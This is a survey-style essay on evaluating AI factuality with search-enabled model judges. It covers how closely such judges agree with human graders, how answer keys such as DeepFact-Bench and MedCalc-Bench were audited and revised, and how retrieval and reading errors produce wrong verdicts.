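The human graders in this study had the reference answers. They could look things up, but they were told to treat the key as the main standard. That may be why they agreed so closely, with a kappa above 0.95 on each set of responses. Their verdicts would also repeat most errors in the key, so a high kappa between SAGE and these graders shows mainly that SAGE can reach the key's answer without seeing it.

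DeepFact-Eval faced harder claims. Huang and colleagues tested it on 621 sentences from 15 research reports, counting "inconclusive" and "contradicted" together as unsupported:

| Checker, running GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Share of supported claims it accepted | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher, a general research agent | 69.1% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
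| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten related claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | $0.21 |

SAFE did worse than a program that accepts everything, which would have scored roughly 60%. This is partly because a sentence failed if SAFE rejected any one of its facts. If a checker accepts each true fact 75% of the time, a sentence with three true facts passes only 42% of the time. Search snippets also rarely contain enough evidence for a technical claim, because the evidence is spread across a paper.

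DeepFact-Eval's own score should be discounted. Experts set the final labels after reviewing the arguments of several checkers, and in the last two rounds the checker they reviewed was DeepFact-Eval (the next section explains the procedure). Wherever its arguments persuaded them, its score on this test also improved. DeepFact-Eval is also expensive, at $1.16 a claim, or about $350 for a report with 300 claims.

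*MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) uses search more sparingly. It tests models that process audio clips, and many of its questions contain traps, such as a reference to an invented book. The judge reads a text description of the clip and a rubric that defines what counts as an unsupported answer to that question. It may search up to three times, but only if the question concerns outside knowledge and the description lacks the evidence.

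Seven graduate researchers labelled 1,000 responses, and the judge agreed with them on 90.1%, with a kappa of 0.797. People agreed with one another about four percentage points more often. Soi and colleagues had used the same labelled responses to revise the rubrics and the judge's instructions, and took the judge's worked examples from them, so the 90.1% probably overstates the judge's agreement with people. It is also little evidence that search helps, because when they added the judge's components one at a time, the rubric brought the largest gain and web search changed almost nothing. A rubric written for each question partly replaces a key, even though it doesn't contain the answer.

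Political claims seem to be harder for search-enabled models. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) asked 15 models, some with web search, to predict the verdicts of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. It concluded that even models with reasoning and search needed someone to select the evidence for them to check claims reliably.

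### OpenAI's web-enabled grader

AI companies use judges of this kind to report how often their own products are wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied GPT-5, describes a grading model with web access that looks for factual errors in responses to typical ChatGPT requests. People independently assessed claims that the grader had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI reported that the grader "tends to correctly identify more factual errors than humans". It does not say how many claims people checked or how often it found the grader right when they disagreed. The comparison also covers only claims the grader extracted, so it would miss false statements in the rest of a response.

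That 75% agreement is low given the small error rates the grader measures. OpenAI's chart of the results, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows incorrect-claim rates of 4.5% for the reasoning version of GPT-5, 9.6% for the standard version, 12.7% for the older o3 and 12.9% for GPT-4o. If people and the grader disagreed on a quarter of the claims in responses like these, they would disagree on more claims than the grader marked incorrect for any of the four models.

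OpenAI used a procedure closer to SAFE for two public sets of requests. The model o3, which was also one of the models under test, listed the factual claims in each response. Other copies of o3 then received the claims in batches of ten, browsed the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure. These copies also received the original request and the full response, so the claims did not need rewriting to stand alone.

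A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, still used a web-enabled grader. It was applied to three sets of requests: fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had reported an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. By OpenAI's count, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. The section on these tests doesn't report how often the grader agreed with people. OpenAI presents the results as comparisons between models on deliberately hard requests, not as error rates for ordinary use. A flawed grader can still give a valid comparison, but only if it errs about equally on both models, and the two judges that marked Omni-MATH-2 did not treat all models alike.

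### Questions about the future

Forecasting benchmarks depend even more on someone looking up the answers, because the answers don't exist when the builders write the questions. One question might be "Will the Veltham Bridge close for repairs before 1 March?" After that date, somebody has to resolve the question, which means finding out what happened and recording yes or no. A search-enabled model can do this for thousands of questions. Its verdict then becomes the answer key, so missing a report of the closure would penalize the best forecasters most. A "no" is also harder to establish than a "yes", because the model must decide that it has searched enough to treat the lack of reports as evidence.

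Badshah and colleagues tested a related skill, grading responses without a key, on FreshQA, a set of questions about recent events. With GPT-4o mini as its judge, SAGE gave the same verdict as a keyed grader on 75% to 91% of responses, depending on which model had answered. The same judge agreed with the keyed grader on 59% to 70% when it worked from memory. If the keyed grader was right, even the higher rates would leave many errors in a key. But the keyed grader may sometimes have been wrong, because its key dated from December 2024 and the experiments ran in 2025. Where an answer had changed in between, SAGE could disagree with the keyed grader because it had newer information.

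### Agreement and accuracy

The usual objection to this evidence is that matching fallible people does not make a judge accurate. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) had people decide whether sources supported the claims in 30 examples. The people agreed with one another 78.2% of the time, and a model judge agreed with them 93.1% of the time. The judge evidently answered as people do, but because the people disagreed so often, matching them is weak evidence that it was right.

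Agreement among annotators has the same limit. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), two extra people relabelled 50 claims using the passages that the original annotators had found, and their labels matched the originals on 94%. This check could reveal a misread passage, but not a better source that everyone had missed.

Defenders reply that when the judge disagrees with a human label, the judge is more often right. They point to SAFE's 76 wins in 100 disagreements and to OpenAI's inspection of its grader. Huang and colleagues report that DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 90 of 200 labels from ExpertQA, a set of model answers labelled by experts. Fourteen of the 90 sentences in dispute made no checkable claim. Experts relabelled 30 of the rest without seeing the old label or the model's verdict, and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. One sentence originally labelled correct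 said that an in-memory database does not save data to disk, although many do.

The reply rests on the reasonable principle that a verdict with evidence should outweigh a failure to find any. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* applies this principle to human annotators. When one annotator finds a source that supports or refutes a claim and another finds too little to decide, the verdict with the source prevails. A model that searches widely will often be the one with a source.

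The reviews are still less independent than they look. The ExpertQA experts could use search engines and language models, so they may have found the same pages as DeepFact-Eval and made the same mistakes. The results were closer on SciFact, a set of scientific claims with the evidence attached. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 29 of 188 labels, and in 12 of these cases the attached evidence did not support the label. For example, the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer was labeled as supported, but the study's finding of no convincing link applied only to the gene's common variants. Experts could settle ten of the other 17 cases, and they sided with the original label in six. Huang and colleagues estimate DeepFact-Eval's true accuracy on SciFact at 94.7%, up from 84.6%. That estimate counts all 12 poorly supported labels as false, though a label can be true even if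 its attached evidence is poor. As with Omni-MATH-2, reviewing only the disagreements also misses any mistakes that the checker and the labels share.

Known-answer items avoid these problems because the correct verdict is fixed in advance. SmolAgents, a general-purpose search agent running GPT-4.1, gave the right verdict on 104 of Huang and colleagues' 143 hidden items, against 87 for the specialists. This is better evidence for this view than any rate of agreement, since it shows a searching model judging more accurately than specialists. But both the agent and the specialists would have scored higher by rejecting every item, and planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that models make on their own.

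## Third view: the answer key should change when a model brings evidence against it

Huang and colleagues keep the answer key but let the models it scores dispute it, so that a searching model is not marked down when it is right and the key is wrong. They call this procedure Audit-then-Score. Other teams have used models to audit existing keys in medicine, science and software.

### How Audit-then-Score works

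Each entry in the key holds a claim, the report it came from, a verdict, and a rationale, which gives the reasons and sources for the verdict. People write the first version. A new model, the challenger, then takes the test:

1. The challenger gives a verdict and a rationale for every claim.
2. Wherever its verdict differs from the key, its verdict and rationale become a proposal to change the entry.
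3. An auditor, either a person or another model, compares the proposed rationale with the stored one. The auditor accepts the proposal only if its evidence or reasoning is stronger.
4. The maintainers enter the accepted changes and publish a new version of the key.
5. They score the challenger's verdicts from step 1 against the new version.

Suppose the key marks the sentence "The Veltham Bridge opened in 1934 and carried cars from the first day" as supported, and the stored rationale cites a web page that reads "road and rail bridge, opened 1934". The challenger answers "contradicted" and cites page 14 of a county history, which dates the first cars to 1936. The auditor only has to decide which source settles the question, and doesn't have to search for evidence. If the auditor accepts the challenge, page 14 becomes the stored rationale, and the next challenger has to produce stronger evidence.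 If the challenger instead cites an article about a different Veltham Bridge, the auditor should reject the proposal, and the challenger loses the point.

The order of the last two steps affects the score. If a challenger disagrees with 20 labels out of 100, ordinary scoring gives it 80%. If the auditor first accepts 12 of its proposals, the challenger scores 92%. Every accepted proposal raises the challenger's score, so an auditor who is too easily persuaded inflates that score.

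### Specialists before and after auditing

Huang and colleagues built their benchmark, DeepFact-Bench, this way. They recruited PhD students in five fields, including public health and control theory, and had each write six research questions on topics close to their own published work. Three AI systems wrote reports on the questions, and each student chose one report from each system to check. The team sampled about 40 claims per report, favouring those that were central to the report or that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful.

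The team hid 143 known-answer items among these claims. The specialists, working without model assistance, scored 60.8% on them. To make a false item, the team altered a real sentence and confirmed by hand that the change introduced an error. One change turned "about one" antibiotic-resistance gene "per 1,000 bacterial cells" into one per 300. Another made persistence the primary factor behind language learners' listening scores, when the original sentence called it one factor. The true items were narrow claims with a citation that a model and then a person had checked. The specialists knew that the work contained hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

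In three more rounds, the specialists reviewed the verdicts and rationales of increasingly strong agents. They did not know how strong each agent was, and the team told them that both the agents' verdicts and their own contained mistakes.

| Round | Agent under review | Accuracy on known-answer items | Claims needing expert work | Share of all expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
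| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | about 86% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The three audit rounds together took about half as much expert time as the first labelling. Later rounds had fewer disputes, and the specialists spent less time on each claim because they already knew the reports and the evidence. Each claim took about 70% less time in the last round than in the first round.

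Specialists who simply copied the agent would also have improved. Huang and colleagues therefore tracked who was right before and after an audit. Their percentages, which match the first audit round, convert to these counts:

| Specialist at first | Agent | Specialist after the audit | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
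| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

After the audit, the specialists were right on 115 items and the agent alone was right on 104, so the specialists were choosing between the two verdicts with some skill.

These counts also give a rough idea of how good a challenger has to be. When only the agent was right, the specialist accepted the correction in 32 of 40 cases, or 80%. When only the specialist was right, the specialist gave way in 4 of 23, or 17%. Let r be the share of disputes in which the challenger is right. Auditing then corrects 0.80r of the disputed labels and spoils 0.17(1 − r) of them, so the key improves if

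0.80r > 0.17(1 − r), which means r > 0.18 or so.

A rule that accepted every challenge would need r above 0.5. In this round r was 40/63, or 0.63, which leaves a wide margin, although the 17% is based on only four mistakes.

The last row of the table is more troubling because it shows 16 items on which the specialist and the agent made the same mistake, and none of those labels changed. Audit-then-Score sends only disagreements to the auditor, so an error that the key and the challenger share stays in the key until a different challenger disputes it. Some of the later gains must have come this way, since the specialists ended the third round with only 13 items wrong.

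Some of the improvement may also have come from the rechecking itself. The specialists returned to the same claims up to three times, and the experiment had no group that rechecked its labels without an agent's help.

### Fewer audits, stricter audits and model auditors

Auditing every dispute takes expert time, so Huang and colleagues replayed the experiment as if the auditors had checked only a random subset of the disputes in each round. They left the key unchanged for unaudited disputes.

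| Share of disputes audited | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
| 75% | 73.4% | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| 100% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 90.9% |

By the third round, skipping a quarter of the disputes led to a loss of only 1.4 points. A label missed in one audit can come up again in the next if the next challenger also disputes it.

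The team also tried a stricter rule, under which a label changed only if a specialist and a model auditor both accepted the proposal. This rule raised accuracy after the second round from 86% to 88% but lowered accuracy after the third from 90.9% to 90.2%. It blocked some bad changes and some good ones. On 143 items, these differences amount to one to three labels.

Models can also do the auditing. In a separate test, each of the three agents first judged the claims alone and then audited another agent's verdicts. In every pairing, the verdicts after the audit were more accurate than the audited agent's original ones. It made little difference whether a strong agent audited a weak one or the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the evidence the agents have already found limits accuracy more than the auditor's skill does. If so, a better auditor will not fix an error in the key when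 no challenger has found the decisive source. Maintainers should therefore spend their money on challengers that search better, and could leave much of the comparing to a model.

### MedCalc-Bench: a key that a model helped to write

The case for revising a key is stronger when an older model produced part of it. MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can read a patient's notes and work out a medical score, such as stroke risk. Its 1,047 test items cover 55 calculators. To make the labels, GPT-3.5 matched notes to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the relevant values from each note, and scripts computed the score. A response counts as correct if it falls within 5% of the label.

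One item asks for a patient's albumin-corrected anion gap, a measure of acid in the blood. The calculation subtracts chloride and bicarbonate from sodium, 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, and adjusts for albumin, a blood protein. GPT-4 had mistaken the patient's haemoglobin, 17.1, for albumin. An albumin value that high is physiologically impossible, and adding the adjustment, 2.5 × (4 − 17.1), turned 30 into −2.75. The notes contain no albumin value, so the right response is that the corrected gap cannot be computed. Another item applies a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was dangerously low.

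Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited the test labels in three phases. Physicians took part only in the last phase, apart from a spot check of seven items. In the first phase, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received each label with the values and rules behind it, searched the web for the correct formula, and checked for clinically important mistakes. The team ran the model five times per item and flagged a label if at least four runs found such a mistake, which resulted in 279 flagged labels, or 26.6%.

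In the second phase, the team hid the label so that it could not sway the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out each score from the notes, using web search and code, and could answer that the notes didn't allow a score. The team generally kept an answer only if four of five runs agreed on it, which left 887 items. On 220 of these, the new answer differed from the label by more than 5%, and on 66 the model concluded that no score could be computed. These 286 items are 27.3% of the test set.

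In the third phase, three physicians on the team worked out the scores for 50 items on which the old and new labels disagreed strongly. Each item went to one physician, who saw neither label. The new labels matched the physicians' scores on 37 of the 50 items (74%) and the original labels matched on 10 (20%), so for at least three items the physician's score matched neither label.

Ye and colleagues call 27% a minimum, because the 160 items without a stable new answer are probably the hardest and may contain more errors. But the figure counts every dispute as an error in the original label, and the physicians sided with the original label in a fifth of the disputes they settled. If that rate holds for all 286 disputes, about 229 of the original labels are wrong, or 22% of the test set. The true figure could be higher or lower, but a large part of the key was wrong.

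Some of the disputes have no single right answer. Many notes follow a patient for weeks, and the question doesn't say whether to compute the score at admission or at discharge. Official rules also change. To compare opioid doses, American guidance from 2016 used a conversion factor of 12 for a large daily dose of methadone, and the current guidance uses 4.7. These items need a date, a named guideline or a label marking them unanswerable, rather than a corrected number.

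The errors had lowered the scores of leading models considerably. Ye and colleagues ran four of these models on the 887 items in February 2026. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, 16 to 23 points lower than against the revised ones. The direction of this difference is credible because the physicians preferred the new labels by a wide margin, but its size is less certain. Nearly all the new labels come from one model, and other models with search and code tools may agree with that model even where it is wrong. The team similarly notes that its voting rule can fail because five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro can all misread a scoring rule in the same way.

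A wrong key can also damage models trained on it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Ye and colleagues used this method to train two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 items with the same settings. They rewarded one copy for matching the original labels and the other for matching recomputed labels.

| Test | Trained on original labels | Trained on recomputed labels |
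|---|---|---|
| 50 items scored by physicians | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 items with revised labels | 62.6% | 71.4% |

Both copies started at 28% on the physicians' items. The 13.5-point gap there probably exaggerates the ordinary effect, because the team chose items with large disagreements. The second test favours the copy trained on the same kind of label. Better labels made little difference beyond the scores the model had practised, with an average advantage of 0.9 points on a set of medical examination questions and two later revisions of MedCalc-Bench.

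### Auditing the tests as well as the answers

In many recent benchmarks, an agent repairs a program or analyses a data file, and a testing program checks the result. The answer key is then a reference solution and the testing program rather than a list of answers, and these can contradict the instructions. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. The instructions for one task require a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for molecular structure, but the testing program searches the list for the name "Foscarnet", so it fails anyone who follows the instructions.

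The BenchGuard tool gives a model a task's instructions, solution, testing program and description of the computer environment, and prompts it to find conflicts among them. It found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's builders confirmed, although nine subject specialists had helped review the tasks before release. In 50 biology tasks that experts had already re-reviewed, five models running BenchGuard found a combined 20 of the 24 problems the experts had corrected. Auditing the 50 tasks cost less than $15.

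*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. One agent downloads a benchmark and records where each task's instructions, reference answer and tests are. A second agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, opens the files and looks for faults in the instructions, the environment or the evaluation, including wrong reference answers. To rate a fault, it estimates whether most of five competent developers, given only the instructions, would produce work that the tests reject. If so, the task has a problem. Difficulty alone does not count. The agent lists the files that support each finding and suggests a repair.

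The auditor reported at least one major fault in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%. The rate of major faults was lowest in mathematics, at 13.2%, and above 41% in medicine and AI safety. Checking costs about 60 cents a task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.

These are the auditor's reports, and some of them are wrong. Wang and colleagues compared them with several kinds of outside evidence:

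| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Repairs by the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks | The auditor found 14 of 21 problems, or 17 counting partial matches |
| Human review of 56 major findings from 12 prominent benchmarks | 73% correct, or 91% counting partly correct findings |
| Human review of 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs | 92% correct, or 96% counting partly correct findings |

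The repairs are the best evidence, because the maintainers made them without seeing the audit. The auditor also flagged two SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had singled out when it stopped using that benchmark. The auditor could also read records of agents attempting the tasks for the last row of the table and for Terminal-Bench 2, which exposed faults that the files alone did not show.

People checked the auditor's findings on only 12 benchmarks, far fewer than the headline figure covers. If 73% of major findings are correct on every benchmark, the share of tasks with a major fault is closer to 19% than to 26%. The share of findings that are correct may well be lower outside those 12. The auditor reported major faults in 115 of 116 tasks in PrefCleanBench and in 195 of the 200 it examined from ClinBench, and people checked neither benchmark. Counts this high could come from one real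 defect that runs through a whole benchmark, or from an error by the auditor about how the benchmark works.

On SWE-bench Verified, removing the tasks flagged as having major faults raised the leading system's score from the published 79.2% to 84.1%, and removing those with any fault raised it to 90.8%. The top three systems kept their places in both cases, but when all the flagged tasks were removed, one lower-ranked system rose eight places and another fell eight. Removing sound but hard tasks would also raise scores, so the increase alone does not confirm the audit. Wang and colleagues checked whether their auditor was only flagging tasks that agents had failed, and found that it also flagged many that agents had passed.

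Neither tool edits a benchmark by itself. Tu and colleagues have experts adjudicate BenchGuard's findings, and warn that its confidence scores are not calibrated probabilities. The precision figures support that caution, since roughly one change in four would have been at least partly mistaken if a program had applied every major finding in the sample of 56.

### Drift toward the challengers

Huang and colleagues go further than the two auditing tools by planning to let model auditors make most future changes to DeepFact-Bench. They recognise that the key could then drift toward the reasoning style and search habits of the models that revise it. Suppose a challenger trusts recent review articles too readily, and an auditor with the same habit accepts its proposals. The next challenger with this habit will agree with the new labels, while a model with better judgement will lose points for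 disagreeing with them. The last two challengers in their experiment were already the same checker running on different models.

As safeguards, they propose that maintainers keep every version of the key and publish a list of changes. Maintainers would start an audit only when a challenger does better than the current key on the hidden known-answer items, and would watch those items for signs of decline. Experts would audit the key again once changes add up to more than 5% of the verdicts (at least 32 of the 621 in the test set).

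The 5% rule limits how much models can change the key before a person reviews it. It misses errors in the original key that the models share, because those errors produce no changes to count. Having experts occasionally check a random sample of undisputed labels would cover that gap. The MedCalc-Bench audit has the same gap, since its physicians saw only disputed items.

### Scores from different versions

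A score on a changing key means little without the version number. Ye and colleagues ran two Anthropic models on the first release of MedCalc-Bench and on version 1.2, which the benchmark's builders published in November 2025:

| Model | First release | Version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.7% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.6% | 80.5% |

The smaller model scores higher on the new version than the larger model does on the old one, so anyone who compared the two scores without knowing the versions would rank the models in the wrong order. Anthropic had published scores of 47.9% and 54.4% for these models without naming a version, and Ye and colleagues had to infer from their own runs that the company had probably used the first release.

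Huang and colleagues ask researchers to report the benchmark version with every result, and to compare results over time either on one frozen version or by re-marking the stored responses with the same key. Re-marking is easy if only the labels have changed, but it is not enough for MedCalc-Bench. Ye and colleagues estimate that version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the test items and their annotations, so models would have to answer the new items before they could be marked.

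### Are the known-answer items too easy?

The rise from 60.8% to 90.9% is the main evidence that auditing improves a key. That evidence and two of the safeguards depend on known-answer items, which differ from ordinary claims in important ways. The team could plant an error without being expert in the subject, because it only had to confirm that its change made a sentence false. It chose true items for their narrow scope and clear citation. An ordinary claim in a research report may draw on several papers that partly conflict, and a good auditor may have to conclude that the evidence is inconclusive.

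The mix of true and false items is different too. Planted errors made up 84% of the known-answer items, whereas 27% of the other claims in the test set were unsupported. Auditors who merely grew more suspicious would therefore appear to improve. Take two invented auditors:

| | Trusting auditor | Suspicious auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts true claims | 90% | 60% |
| Rejects false claims | 60% | 90% |
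| Accuracy on the known-answer items | 65% | 85% |
| Accuracy on ordinary claims | 82% | 68% |

Switching from the first auditor to the second raises accuracy on the hidden items by 20 points and lowers it on the ordinary claims by 14. Nothing suggests that the specialists changed this much. Their final accuracy of 90.9% is above the 84% they would get by rejecting every item, but their 80.4% after the first audit round is below it. Separate results for true and false items would show how much of the gain came from a greater tendency to reject, and a hidden set with the same mix as the ordinary claims would detect drift better.

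About a month after the last round, Huang and colleagues asked the specialists to label the ordinary claims again, and 92.7% of the new labels matched the old ones. This shows that the specialists' judgements were stable, but they could see all the agents' verdicts and rationales while relabelling, so the same rationales could have misled them both times.

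## How search and reasoning errors turn into wrong verdicts

A judge that uses search can make mistakes when it splits the answer into claims, writes queries, finds documents, chooses which to rely on, reads them, or turns its findings into a score. A mistake at any of these steps can lead to a false rejection, in which the judge marks a true claim as unsupported, or a false acceptance, in which it marks a false claim as supported.

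### Splitting the answer into claims

Splitting an answer into single claims can remove the words needed to check them. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* gives an example from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which credits Taylor Hackford with directing *The Devil's Advocate*. If the split leaves only "the film" in place of the title, the judge can't identify which film to look up. It may find nothing and reject a true claim, or it may find that Hackford directed some film and accept the claim, even if the answer had named a film by someone else.

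SAFE rewrites each fact so that it stands alone, but a claim can look complete and still be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues ran DeepFact-Eval on a set of claims taken from model answers. One claim gave 1975 as the year Lawson was founded, which is correct for the Japanese company Lawson, Inc., but the brand began with an American dairy store in 1939. DeepFact-Eval rejected the claim, and the researchers agreed with the rejection and not with the original label. If the original answer was about shops in Japan, however, the claim was true, and DeepFact-Eval rejected it because splitting the answer into separate claims had removed that context.

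SAFE also discards claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question. The BAFE researchers saw no completely irrelevant claims in the answers they studied, and they cite earlier work in which this filter removed relevant ones. A discarded claim gets no verdict, so the score rises if the filter removes mostly false claims and falls if it removes mostly true ones.

### Writing the query

A query that repeats a claim tends to return pages that resemble the claim, including its mistakes. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots with web search handle questions that contain a false premise. One question asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative programme for government, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article behind the question gave a figure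 of 53% but attributed it to the Center for Progressive Reform. A search for the figure would find it easily but could miss the question's false attribution.

Four chatbots answered 88% to 96% of ordinary news questions correctly, but on questions with a false premise, their accuracy ranged from 19% for GPT-5 to 70% for Grok 4. Guessing among the six options would give about 17%. GPT-5 accepted the false premise in 64% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 20%. Suzgun and colleagues say the models took the user's claims as true and then searched for information that fit them.

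These models had to answer questions. A judge's job is easier in one respect, because it can reject a claim it notices is false without working out the right answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, noticed 78% of the false premises but chose the correct option only 46% of the time. But a judge that doesn't notice a false claim will accept it, and may cite a real page in support. The test was also small, with 100 English-language questions per model.

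A judge's own beliefs can steer its queries in the same way. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines whether search agents look for new information or only confirm what they already know. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, leading agents on established benchmarks mostly used the web to confirm answers they already had, and they did much worse on questions beyond their knowledge. A judge that searches like this gains little when its first guess is right, and finds a citation for its mistake when the guess is wrong. SAGE partly guards against this by writing its first query from the question alone.

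### Missing the decisive document

The main test by Suzgun and colleagues gives an idea of how often search itself is at fault. Over 14 days in February 2026, they wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC News stories in six languages, and put them to six commercial chatbots. The chatbots, which newer models have since overtaken, answered 88.1% correctly. Three language models then sorted the 1,497 errors by cause:

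| Cause of the wrong answer | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8% |
| Found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| Found the right information but gave a malformed answer | 9.2% |
| Overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
| Misread the correct source | 3.3% |
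| Confused dates or used outdated information | 1.8% |
| Dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

Failures to find the right source make up 71.5% of the errors. This figure is approximate, since all three models agreed on the cause in only 54.5% of cases, and in 9.4% each named a different one. The questions also asked for single details, such as a date or a figure, which are easy to read off once the right article is found. Claims that depend on several papers leave more room for misreading.

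When a chatbot finds nothing, it can still guess, and with search switched off these chatbots got 51% to 61% of the US and Canadian questions right. A judge needs a rule for missing evidence, and most checkers treat it as lack of support. A missed document therefore leads them to reject a true claim, but does no harm if the claim is false. FActScore, which checks a biography against a single Wikipedia page, rejected the claim about *The Devil's Advocate* because Flaherty's page doesn't name the film's director, although the film's own page does.

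Finding a similar document can be worse than finding none, because the judge can then cite it to support a wrong verdict. A BBC story in Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. When asked about it, chatbots that searched found English pages giving 10 to 12% and answered from those. A judge that found the same pages would reject the correct answer, 7%, and accept "10 to 12%" from a chatbot that had made the same mistake. Suzgun and colleagues saw similar wrong substitutions in chatbots from all four companies they tested, which suggests that using a judge from a different company offers only limited protection. The chatbots were right on 79% of the Hindi questions and on 89% to 91% of the questions in each other language.

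### Sources that conflict or go out of date

A judge that finds the right subject may still have to choose between conflicting sources. Huang and colleagues' labelling rules settle such conflicts by credibility. A sentence counts as supported only if no equally credible source contradicts any part of it. It counts as inconclusive if the evidence conflicts without a clear resolution. Their scoring treats "inconclusive" as unsupported, so an unresolved conflict counts against the claim.

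Old sources usually make a judge more likely to accept claims that later work has overturned, but a preference for recent evidence can cause a false rejection if the newer study measured something slightly different. One claim in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, is that ADHD medication doesn't raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The evidence attached to the claim supports it. DeepFact-Eval rejected it because newer studies with longer follow-up report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. However, some of that increase is in conditions such as high blood pressure, and the claim is about serious events.

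*SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects questions for which web searches return conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. GPT-4.1 and similar models answered almost none of the hardest set correctly. The team chose that set because such models fail on it, so the result shows that such questions exist but not how common they are. Most of the checkers that Huang and colleagues compared use GPT-4.1.

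Search can also make a model more likely to answer when it shouldn't. Xie and colleagues gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of which had no definite answer. Some of these rested on a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") and others were ambiguous ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). Access to search raised average accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the other half, where the right response was to withhold an answer, the individual results average 53.6% without search and 47.7% with it. Most of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B. The average drop for the other eight is about 2.5 points.

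The effect of extra searches was clearer in OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. Its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, while its ability to withhold an answer kept getting worse. Across models, irrelevant results made the problem worse, but results that directly showed a question to be unanswerable helped. For a judge, withholding an answer means returning the verdict "inconclusive". A judge that keeps searching may eventually find a page that seems to settle a claim the evidence leaves open.

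### Misreading the evidence

Search snippets can mislead a judge even when the search finds the right subject, as SAFE's errors show. The BAFE paper describes two cases in which SAFE rejected a true claim that BAFE accepted.

One claim was that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. SAFE's snippets described him as an actor and theatre director and listed some films, but broke off before describing any stage work. Several also carried the notice "Missing: career plays". Google adds this notice when a page lacks some of the search terms, but a model can mistake it for evidence against the claim. BAFE checked Gasalla's Wikipedia page, which describes a stage career beginning in 1964.

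The other claim was that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. SAFE's searches kept returning a snippet that began "75 wins & 50 nominations. Academy Awards, USA." The 50 nominations were for awards of all kinds, but SAFE counted them as Academy Award nominations and rejected the claim. The repetition may have made the figure look better established, although every copy came from the same page. BAFE's single search returned the same snippet, along with one from Wikipedia that mentioned the four nominations.

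The researchers blame the repeated searches, but BAFE and SAFE also differ in other ways. BAFE reads the top five results with their titles and deletes the "Missing" notices, while SAFE reads three snippets without titles. Of the 786 facts in the study, BAFE agreed with the annotators on 89.3% and SAFE on 84.5%, a difference of 38 facts. The two cases illustrate that difference, but the researchers chose them to show BAFE's strengths.

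Judges can also apply different standards to the same evidence. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, tested this on 11,943 claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro made in answer to medical, economic and general questions. Each claim cited a YouTube video. Three judges read the video's transcript, title, description and upload date, and decided whether these supported the claim. The judges did not search for anything, so their disagreements came only from how they read and judged the text.

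| Judge | Claims marked unsupported, by subject area |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.8% to 6.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.7% to 6.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% to 18.7% |

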